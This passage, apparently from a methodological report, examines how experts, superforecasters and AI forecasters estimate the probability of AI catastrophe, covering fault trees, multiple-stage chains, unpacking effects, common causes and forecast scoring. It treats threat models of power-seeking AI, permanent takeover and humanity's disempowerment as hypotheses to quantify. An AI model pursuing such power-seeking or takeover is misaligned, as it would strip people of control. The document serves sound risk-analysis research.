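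The 2026 panel also gave forecasts within two branches. In the slow branch, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid branch it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 1% in the slow branch and 5% in the rapid one. If these were the only two branches and the medians were one person's beliefs, the unconditional 2% would imply a weight of 25% on rapid progress:

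0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

The real weight could be quite different, because many futures lie between the two branches and medians need not obey the law of total probability. But an analyst who puts the chance of rapid progress well above 25% has a reason to use a figure above 2%. The medians for the two branches by 2100 are 2% and 10%.

### How far thresholds explain the conflict

The Delphi experts and the 2026 panel used very different thresholds for an AI catastrophe. The Delphi experts give a 21% chance of one by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone, 70 times the 0.3% that the 2026 panel gives for an AI catastrophe of any kind. But the panel's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. The Delphi threshold can also be met without any deaths, by a financial loss of $100 billion. The FBI recorded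 nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about a fifth of that amount, though only part of it would have been due to AI.

The 2026 panel's answers to its other question allow a fairer comparison. The experts gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If it did, they put the chance of this happening by 2031 at about one in four. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, close to the Delphi study's 21%, so the difference in thresholds seems to account for most of the 70-fold gap.

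The two groups still disagree somewhat. If they agreed completely, the 16% should be well above the 21%, since it covers every kind of AI disaster and requires only 50 deaths. It may be lower partly because Saeri and colleagues also counted harms such as a global collapse of democracy, and partly because they used means, which a few very worried experts can raise. They also suspect that experts had different routes to the threshold in mind, some thinking of deaths and others of money.

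News reports also omit thresholds. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that "could kill millions". This wording doesn't make clear that a purely financial disaster also counted.

None of the thresholds in the table matches existential catastrophe. A permanent AI takeover of the world that killed few people would not count in the tournament or in the 2026 panel's question about a tenth of humanity. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 5% risk by 2070 beside the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100, but Carlsmith's figure includes such takeovers. Conversely, most disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would not be existential. The panels' figures therefore cannot serve directly as the probability of a tree's top event.

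### Who is on the panel, and how hard they think

Every panel depends on whom its organizers find and who agrees to take part. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through their own contacts and the recommendations of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves on a public form. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Participants rated only the risks they had expertise in, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Someone who studies AI weapons probably knows more about them than a generalist does, but may have chosen the subject because it seemed dangerous.

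The tournament had the opposite problem, according to Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. In an account quoted by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he met. The organizers spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely at the evidence against this. Another participant recalled losing motivation because the tournament demanded so much effort.

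McCluskey's account is one person's view, and he saw only a small fraction of the participants. But it is a reason not to assume that the tournament's figures came from months of concentrated thought about AI.

Discussion can also cause anchoring, which pulls people's answers toward a number they have just seen. In the second and third Delphi rounds, participants saw how everyone had answered before, with their own earlier answers already filled in. Some may have moved toward the middle because they learned something, and others because the middle felt safe. The final figures don't show how many moved for each reason. Saeri and colleagues tried to avoid one anchor by describing the scenario with new safeguards only briefly, because they feared that a specific budget would influence the answers. As a result, different experts may have imagined different policies.

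Using AI forecasters does not remove the problem of anchoring, because language models learn from text that includes published estimates. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers, and almost never named malicious use. But 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk considers it unlikely that the answers are independent judgments. Models that have absorbed the same opinion polls provide closer to one independent judgment than to 241, so their agreement is not strong evidence for giving the misalignment branch most of the weight.

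The forecasting systems in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook deserve more attention than a chatbot answering a survey. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That record comes from events that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Most nodes in a tree are conditional questions, so analysts should be wary of using AI forecasts to fill a whole tree until newer tests are available.

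### Disagreement that survives discussion

Experts and superforecasters in the tournament read one another's arguments for months, but few changed their minds. The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work in 2023 by 22 people chosen because they disagreed. At the end, the concerned group, all domain experts, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

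Pooling hides a split like this. Weighting the two figures equally gives about 10% with the arithmetic mean, or 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds, and neither group believes either number. Reporting both groups' figures and saying where the groups disagree would be more informative.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a stronger conclusion from the spread of published estimates. "Predictions are all over the place because we are clueless," she writes in a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The article contrasts a study in which nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200 with the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The first study's later deadline and less demanding threshold explain part of that gap. But definitions cannot explain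 why the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of 167, because they answered the same question with the same deadline.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that participants who gave high estimates for one kind of risk tended to give high estimates for others, even where the risks had little in common. Someone's estimate for AI may therefore partly reflect how dangerous the world seems to them in general.

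### Whether to defer to superforecasters

The argument for deferring to superforecasters starts from their record. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that, 300 days ahead, they could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Experts on a danger may overrate it, and Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink. Despite skepticism about such numbers, Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

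The tournament's reciprocal scores support the same conclusion, since in both groups people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks. The best-scoring fifth of the experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts, but that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, but no better at predicting the experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, which may fully explain their advantage.

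One argument against deference is that 300 days is much shorter than the 78 years covered by the tournament's questions about 2100. Alexander noticed that the two groups gave similar answers where past data were plentiful, as on global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have occurred and adjust a little. That works well for elections, but there are no past encounters with superhuman AI from which to estimate a frequency.

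This method may also have worked badly for them on AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one. Some forecasting researchers reply that progress in different areas of AI is correlated, so the many misses may be the result of one mistake, which need not recur.

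Even if superforecasters expected AI to develop too slowly, that accounts for only part of their low estimates. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070:

| Median risk of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| From any cause, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' figure rises more than fourfold but is still a sixth of the experts'. A reader who trusts the superforecasters about everything except the speed of AI progress, and is sure that AGI will arrive by 2070, should therefore put the risk at about 1%. This assumes that the superforecasters' judgment of how dangerous AGI would be is separate from their judgment of how fast AI will advance. If they underestimated the speed because they underestimated what AI could do, they may have underestimated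 the danger for the same reason.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should not defer to either group. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that these figures do not come from any validated method, and that a government has to be able to justify restricting people's freedom. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. Their objection is strong against a policy that rests on one pooled number, but weaker as a reason to leave probabilities out altogether, since a government that takes no precautions is also relying on a judgment about the risk, even if it is unstated.

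An analyst can also defer to a group only in part, and to different degrees at different nodes. Superforecasters have a relevant record on whether governments will pass a law or companies will delay a release in the next two years, but not on whether a superhuman system would keep the goals its developers gave it. For the top event, an analyst can weight each group's estimate by the chance that the group is right. With three-quarters of the weight on the superforecasters' 0.38% and one-quarter on the experts' 3%, the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the experts' figure. Someone who mostly trusts the superforecasters should still end up well above their estimate, unless they are almost certain that the experts are wrong.

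## How the shape of the tree changes the answer

People can estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, or they can estimate the probability of each step that leads to it and multiply. The two methods should agree, but when the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters try both on Carlsmith's argument in 2022 and 2023, their direct estimate was about five times the product of the steps.

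The superforecasters first reviewed Carlsmith's report and answered on their own. They then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and made their final updates in May 2023. The table gives the medians of their last answers.

| Premise (by 2070) | Median, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 80% | 80% |
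| There are strong incentives to build them | 90% | 72% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 58% | 42% |
| Power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | **0.2%** |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. When Good Judgment asked for the probability that all six were true, the median answer was 1%.

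Both figures describe the same event, so routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out cannot explain the gap. Some of it may come from multiplying medians, and some from forecasters whose answers were inconsistent with each other. If the other five medians were right, the chance that humanity loses power would have to be 24%, instead of 5%, for the product to reach 1%.

Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to the panel on the last premise, which he considers largely an ethical question. Replacing the panel's 40% with his 95% would raise the product to 0.5%, still only half the direct estimate.

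Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is higher than the 1% but has a deadline 130 years later. If AGI arrived in 2065, a catastrophe in 2100 would count towards the 2.4% but not towards the 1%. The two figures are consistent if a little over half of the 2.4% falls after 2070. Reconciling the 2.4% with the product of 0.2% requires the much stronger claim that more than 90% of it falls after 2070.

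### The multiple-stage objection

A low product of branch probabilities may be a sign that people handle long chains badly. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People don't fully account for the earlier steps when they judge the later ones, and they avoid probabilities close to 100% because these feel overconfident. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome.

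Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain about every step, their answers will tend towards 50%, and a chain of n steps will give about 1 in 2ⁿ regardless of the subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

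Soares also tested the effect on himself. His probabilities for a three-step version of the argument multiplied to 77%. When he quickly assigned numbers to all six premises, they multiplied to 69%, even though he was trying to avoid the fallacy. The format moved his estimate by only 8 points, while he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart, so most of their disagreement must be about AI.

The best-known example of the fallacy is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages at which the campaign could fail and put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 2%. Trump won. Events with a 2% chance do happen, so this result alone does not prove the forecast wrong. Soares argues that a campaign that survives the first few stages probably has some underlying strength, which will also help it through the rest. The later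 probabilities should therefore have been much higher than the early ones.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman that estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends the method and denies that he listed extra steps to reach a skeptical answer. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he chose the probability that would justify signing up. He thinks a step-by-step model makes forecasters consider what has to happen, when they would otherwise have little to go on.

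Carlsmith accepts that long chains can bias people, but replies that refusing to divide a claim can hide how much it requires. In his example, someone predicts that you will win the lottery and that lightning will then strike you while a shark is eating you. Anyone who judges this prediction as a whole, rather than part by part, may miss how improbable it is. The forecasters made this kind of mistake when they rated a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a diplomatic break as more likely than the break alone.

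He thinks the argument about AI has at least three separate parts: the technology arrives, alignment proves hard, and humanity fails to cope. A reasonable person can be unsure about each for different reasons. In his exchange with Soares, he suggests making any hidden strength or weakness a separate step. For example, Silver could have estimated how likely Trump was to be an unusually effective campaigner, and then Trump's chance of winning the nomination if he was and if he wasn't.

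*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which an analyst makes an event seem too likely by listing many routes to it. Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 3%. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 26%. If the analyst gives each route 10%, which still sounds modest, the total rises to 65%. Since long lists of steps push the total down instead, an analyst can't avoid bias simply by preferring one kind of tree.

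### What lasting safety would require

Carlsmith had tried to reduce the bias by restating his premises as ways things could go well. Soares thought this made no difference, because any one of the six good outcomes would be enough for survival. Hesitant answers, near 50% for each premise, would still push the estimated chance of survival towards 63 in 64.

Soares instead proposed listing what survival requires. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is good at it. If these had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, all three would hold in only 22.5% of futures. Soares offered the numbers only to show how such an argument feels. Carlsmith found the argument helpful but doubted that survival needs all three, since even a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If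 humanity also survived in 40% of the other futures, its total chance of survival would be 53.5%.

In his review of Carlsmith's report, Lifland proposes starting from the state people want to reach. Players of a strategy board game often aim for a position from which they are very likely to win. The equivalent for AI is a world with almost no chance that anyone builds a system that takes over. An intermediate goal might be an agreement between the main developers to slow down, with safe AI systems helping to police it while researchers work on alignment.

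Lifland thinks the usual framing makes people imagine one dangerous system and forget how many organizations could build one. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that disempowered humanity, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. The chance would be closer to 5% if they all used the same methods and succeeded or failed together. Lasting safety requires every developer to avoid the mistake, or someone to stop those who make it.

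Carlsmith worried that this question was too broad, because whether the future goes well also depends on misuse, disappointing outcomes short of catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that some of these lay outside the report's subject, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent obvious catastrophes.

An analyst can use that narrower question to check a chain. Suppose the world has a 60% chance of reaching a stable state in time, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it does not. The total risk is then 12%. An analyst whose chain gives only 5% has to revise either the chain or these estimates. Changing just one estimate to match the 5% would mean raising the chance of reaching the stable state to 83% or lowering the risk without it to 12.5%.

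### Experiments with missing branches

Psychologists have tested how the layout of a tree affects the people who use it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an experiment on a familiar failure, a car that won't start. Some students saw a full tree with six kinds of cause and a category for all other problems. Others saw trees with three of the six causes missing. Each student estimated how many of every 100 failures to start came from each category. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers.

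| Cause | Full tree | Starting system, ignition and mischief missing | Battery, fuel and engine missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | **14.0%** | **22.7%** |
| "All other" if consistent with the full tree | 7.8% | **46.8%** | **61.1%** |

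The students should have moved the whole share of the missing causes into "all other problems". One group moved only 16% of it and the other moved 28%, and both spread the rest over the causes they could see.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Their figure for "all other problems" should have been 44.1% but was 21.5%. They moved about 41% of the missing share into that category, so their experience seems to have helped, though Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. In a second study, people who saw pruned trees also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

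The second result matters most for a tree of routes to catastrophe. A tree that lists only misalignment and misuse may lead people to give too little weight to everything else, and so to underestimate the total. With a tree of survival stories, people will underestimate the chance that humanity survives for a reason nobody listed, which gives some experimental support to Dung's argument that survival trees overestimate the risk. The size of the effect may be quite different for AI, since the students all knew something about cars.

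Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low figures. People may not think of causes missing from the page (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a heading they can see (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). An analyst can guard against each of these by asking people to list routes before they see the tree, defining the branches precisely, and telling people that the tree is incomplete.

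### Descriptions that make an event seem likelier

A branch can also gain weight when an analyst divides it. According to *Fault Trees*, people judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. If A and B are the only possibilities, then:

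judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking, usually makes people think it is more likely. For example, people think a death is more likely to be from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Brenner and Koehler call the longer phrase an explicit disjunction and the shorter one an implicit disjunction.

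Experience doesn't prevent the effect. Tversky and Koehler found it among Stanford physicians judging a hypothetical patient. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), dividing a hypothesis about a client into four equivalent parts more than doubled the probability experienced auditors gave it. Search planners were also more likely to think a missing person had left the search area if they had first considered five ways this could have happened.

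To see how this could change an estimate of existential risk, suppose, using invented numbers, that catastrophe starts with a support of 1 and survival with 9, and that unpacking either one increases its support by half.

| What the analyst unpacks | Support for catastrophe | Support for survival | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 9 | **10%** |
| Catastrophe, into several routes | 1.5 | 9 | **14%** |
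| Survival, into several stories | 1 | 13.5 | **7%** |
| Both | 1.5 | 13.5 | **10%** |

People judge the risk to be higher when they are given a list of routes to catastrophe and lower when they are given a list of ways to survive. Listing both in similar detail should reduce the bias, though real people may not respond as evenly as the people in this example.

These experiments do not directly test the multiple-stage objection. They concern alternatives, any one of which is enough to produce the outcome, whereas the steps in a chain must all happen. But each step also suggests a way the catastrophe could be avoided, so a chain of six premises gives a reader six reasons to expect survival. It may therefore lower the estimate for much the same reason as a list of survival stories.

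The experiments also do not show which description gives the more accurate answer. A list may remind people of real possibilities they had forgotten, or it may make remote ones seem too likely. Researchers could check the answers about cars against repair records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

### The number of steps

Parameter sensitivity is how much a model's result changes when one input number changes, and structural sensitivity is how much it changes when the steps, branches or links change. The number of steps is the simplest structural choice, and in theory it should not affect the result. If an analyst gives a step a probability of 40% and then divides it in two, the probabilities of the two parts must multiply to 40%, as 80% and 50% do. An analyst who gives both parts 50% has lowered the figure to 25% without any new evidence about AI.

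| Number of steps | Total if each step is 50% | Total if each step is 80% | Probability each step needs for a total of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 79% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 89% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 7% | 94% |

If a catastrophe requires all six steps in a model, someone who thinks it is as likely as not must give the steps an average probability of about 89%. Together these imply only a 50% risk, though each may sound overconfident on its own.

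The same arithmetic applies to survival trees. Going from four layers to eight, each with a 50% chance of failing, would cut the risk from 6.25% to about 0.4%. Additional layers lower the risk only if they would still help after the others had failed. An analyst who counts one safeguard under two names will underestimate the risk.

A sensible precaution is to estimate the total directly before building the tree, then compare the two figures. Good Judgment asked its forecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a significantly different figure from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. A difference shows that something is wrong, but not which figure to trust. If the multiplied figure is lower, the forecaster still has to find which step seems too low or why the direct estimate was too high.

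### The residual branch

The weight of a catch-all branch and the risk within it can both change the estimate of total risk. Suppose the listed branches cover 90% of possible futures and the average risk within them is 5%. If the remaining 10% of futures carry no risk, the total risk is 4.5%. If the risk there is 30%, the total is 7.5%. The pruning experiments suggest that the 10% may be too low. With a weight of 25% and a risk of 30%, the total would be 11.25%, and two-thirds of it would come from futures the analyst had not described.

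Engineers have often overlooked routes to disaster because they examined a system's parts separately and missed how those parts worked together. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers did not realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

An analyst can test a residual branch by asking people who have not seen the tree to write down their own scenarios. If nearly all of these fit the other branches, the analyst has some reason to keep the residual small. If many do not, the residual needs more weight or the tree needs new branches. The test works best with people from different fields, because people who have read the same scenarios will probably overlook the same possibilities.

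### Common causes

Safeguards that look independent can fail together because they share a weakness, which engineers call a common-mode failure. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for several safety systems ran close together, and Slovic and colleagues report that a single fire damaged all five emergency core-cooling systems.

Suppose a plant has five safety systems, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. The chance that all five fail is 1 in 10 billion. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables all of them, the combined chance is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten million times as high. Improving the individual systems would hardly reduce it, so the plant would need to separate their cables to keep one fire from disabling them all.

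A common cause, like a risk factor, can have its own early node. Carlsmith and Soares discussed some possible common causes in the case of AI, including a very rapid increase in AI's abilities and a generally incompetent response by civilization. Either could make several of Carlsmith's later premises more likely at once. Similarly, Carlsmith considered raising his probability of disempowerment because worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may also be worlds in which it can do much worse.

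He was less sure about other links. How hard alignment is seems to be a technical fact that has little to do with when AI arrives or how governments behave. But the premises can be correlated in someone's beliefs. If Yudkowsky turned out to be right about the difficulty of alignment, that would be a reason to trust his other predictions more. A tree of one person's beliefs should therefore include the link, even though a simulation of the world might treat such facts as independent.

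Common causes can also make survival more likely. In Soares's example, three requirements for survival have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. If they are independent, all three hold in 22.5% of futures. If good institutions tended to bring about all three, all three could hold in up to 50% of futures. The objection that people ignore correlations therefore applies to pessimistic chains as well as optimistic ones. Before adding a common cause, an analyst should check whether it affects steps towards catastrophe or requirements for survival.

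### Feedback

A simple chain leaves out how events change people's behavior. An accident may lead to new laws, and a safeguard may encourage people to take more risks. Slovic and colleagues cite dams and levees, which made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss ended up higher than before. A tree that included only the effect on the number of floods would have predicted lower losses.

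An analyst can allow for feedback by dividing the future into periods and letting the events of one period change the probabilities in the next. Suppose the first period has a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe, a 30% chance of a smaller accident and a 68% chance of neither. If neither happens, the risk in the second period is 10%. The table shows how the total risk depends on the response to an accident.

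| Response to an accident | Risk in the second period after an accident | Total risk over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Governments impose effective controls | 3% | **9.7%** |
| Nothing changes | 10% | **11.8%** |
| Rival countries speed up their own AI programs | 15% | **13.3%** |

Soares cited the coronavirus pandemic, which he described as a $10 trillion warning shot, as evidence for his low expectations of governments. He predicted that the world would still not ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He argued that only a few academics back that research, while large companies would defend AI. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling but thought the reaction to nuclear accidents was also instructive. He imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before a worldwide effort stopped it. He thought this could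 lead to bans on research and even threats to bomb large computing centers. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's attitudes, but he expected few such warnings.

A tree with periods includes warning shots as a separate step, as Nanda suggested. In the example, effective controls reduce the total by only about two points because 68% of futures contain no accident to learn from. Stronger institutions would do more good if they also acted without a warning.

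### The horizon

The deadline affects both the total and how much the arrival date of advanced AI matters. Suppose that once such AI exists, it brings a constant 0.2% risk of existential catastrophe each year.

| Advanced AI arrives in | Risk by 2070 | Risk by 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 5.8% | 27% |
| 2065 | 1.0% | 24% |

Early arrival of AI makes the risk by 2070 almost six times as high, but makes little difference to the risk by 2200. Two people who disagree only about when AI will arrive could therefore give very different estimates for 2070 and nearly the same estimate for 2200.

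A constant yearly risk may be the wrong model, however. Soares would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070, because people would have more time to prepare. In his view, an earlier arrival raises the risk whatever the deadline. An analyst who agrees should make the risk depend on the arrival date, because moving only the deadline assumes that a delay doesn't help people prepare.

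### The surroundings as part of the tree

Most of these trees describe the AI system in much more detail than the society around it. In 2026, a participant in AI Safety Camp objected to this while working on a shared tree of arguments about AI risk. The branch about what AI can do had about a dozen nodes, while the branch about the external environment had only two, "conducive human policy" and "sustained capacity for development". Both seemed close to certain.

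The participant built an alternative tree around three conditions:

P(doom) = P(M) × P(C) × P(L)

M means that dangerous conditions in the world can change, C that AI has enough influence to change them, and L (lock-in) that they get worse faster than people can correct them. In this account, danger depends on both the AI and the society's ability to recover, so the same system might be harmless in one society and disastrous in another. The tree also covers a misaligned superintelligence, deliberate misuse and the combined effects of thousands of ordinary AI systems without a separate chain for each.

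This structure is a useful correction, but it has problems. The formula is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. M also seems almost certain, so it adds no more information than the two nodes the participant criticized. The biggest problem is lock-in, which compares two rates at a particular moment. Early in an epidemic, for example, infections may spread faster than doctors can respond, but people may regain control within months. The tree therefore still needs a separate step for permanence.

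An environment node can also be useful in a conventional tree. Suppose that a society has a 70% chance of being resilient when powerful AI arrives and a 30% chance of being fragile, and that the risk of catastrophe is 2% if it is resilient and 12% if it is fragile. The total risk is 5%, which an analyst might also get without the extra node. But the new tree shows that making the society resilient would reduce the risk to 2%, even if the AI were no safer.

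### When the whole model may be wrong

An analyst can examine all these choices and still have the wrong tree. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand, with Anders Sandberg, argued that an estimate of a very small risk should include the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the model is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

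Suppose that a model puts the risk at 0.1%, that there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and that the risk is 5% if it is. The total is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

This total is almost six times the model's own figure, and about 85% of it comes from the possibility of error. More precise inputs would hardly change it. If the model's figure had been 0.0001%, the total would still be 0.5%.

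Allowing for model error has less effect on larger estimates and can lower them. If a model gave 40% and the other numbers stayed the same, the total would be 36.5%. The effect depends on whether the risk would be higher or lower than the model's estimate if the model were wrong. The risk in that case has to be estimated outside the model, such as directly or with a tree that has a different structure.

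The superforecasters' two answers to Carlsmith's argument, a product of 0.2% and a direct estimate of 1%, show how much a modest doubt can matter. Someone who accepted the product, but thought there was a one in six chance that it rested on a serious mistake and that the risk would then be 5%, would also put the total at 1%. Nothing suggests that the panel's members reached their direct estimate this way.

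## Checking the probabilities against events

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, no one will be left to score it, and if the deadline passes safely, the survivors will learn little about how good the forecast was. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another at 20%. Survival is 99% likely on the first view and 80% likely on the second, so surviving would favor the first by a factor of only 1.24. Someone who had trusted the two equally would raise the first view's weight from 50% to 55%.

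Jackson and colleagues contrast AI risk with flood risk, where analysts can test a model on records of real floods. Waiting for such records of AI catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help prevent those catastrophes.

Analysts can still check parts of a tree. Its early nodes concern events that will or will not happen within a few years, such as AI reaching some level of ability. Smaller harms are also observable, and Harford suggests that analysts might learn something about larger risks from those in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. They will learn more if the small and large disasters have the same causes. A wave of AI-assisted fraud, for example, could cost a billion pounds without making a takeover any more likely.

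Analysts can check whether a set of probabilities is coherent without waiting for any events, although a coherent set can still be badly wrong. For example, someone who gives a 10% chance that AI will kill a million people by 2050, and a 30% chance of extinction by 2100 if it does, cannot consistently put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 2%, because the first two answers imply at least 3%.

### The Brier score

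The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score, which is best when they state the probability they really believe.

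The score works poorly for rare events. Suppose 100 unrelated disasters each have a 1% chance of happening this year. One forecaster correctly gives each a 1% chance, and another gives each 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second forecaster scores better. Most of the important nodes in an existential risk tree will never provide even 100 questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions are much more clear-cut than the problems people face outside tournaments.

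### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 172 questions. By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of them, which it scored in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

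| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

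Treating the Olympiad result as a single yes-or-no question gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

The experts did better on AI because they expected faster change, but the same expectation made them less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

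Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Pooling the forecasts made them much more accurate, but they still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The rules' success on such questions offers little reassurance about existential risk, because an existential catastrophe would break with every past trend.

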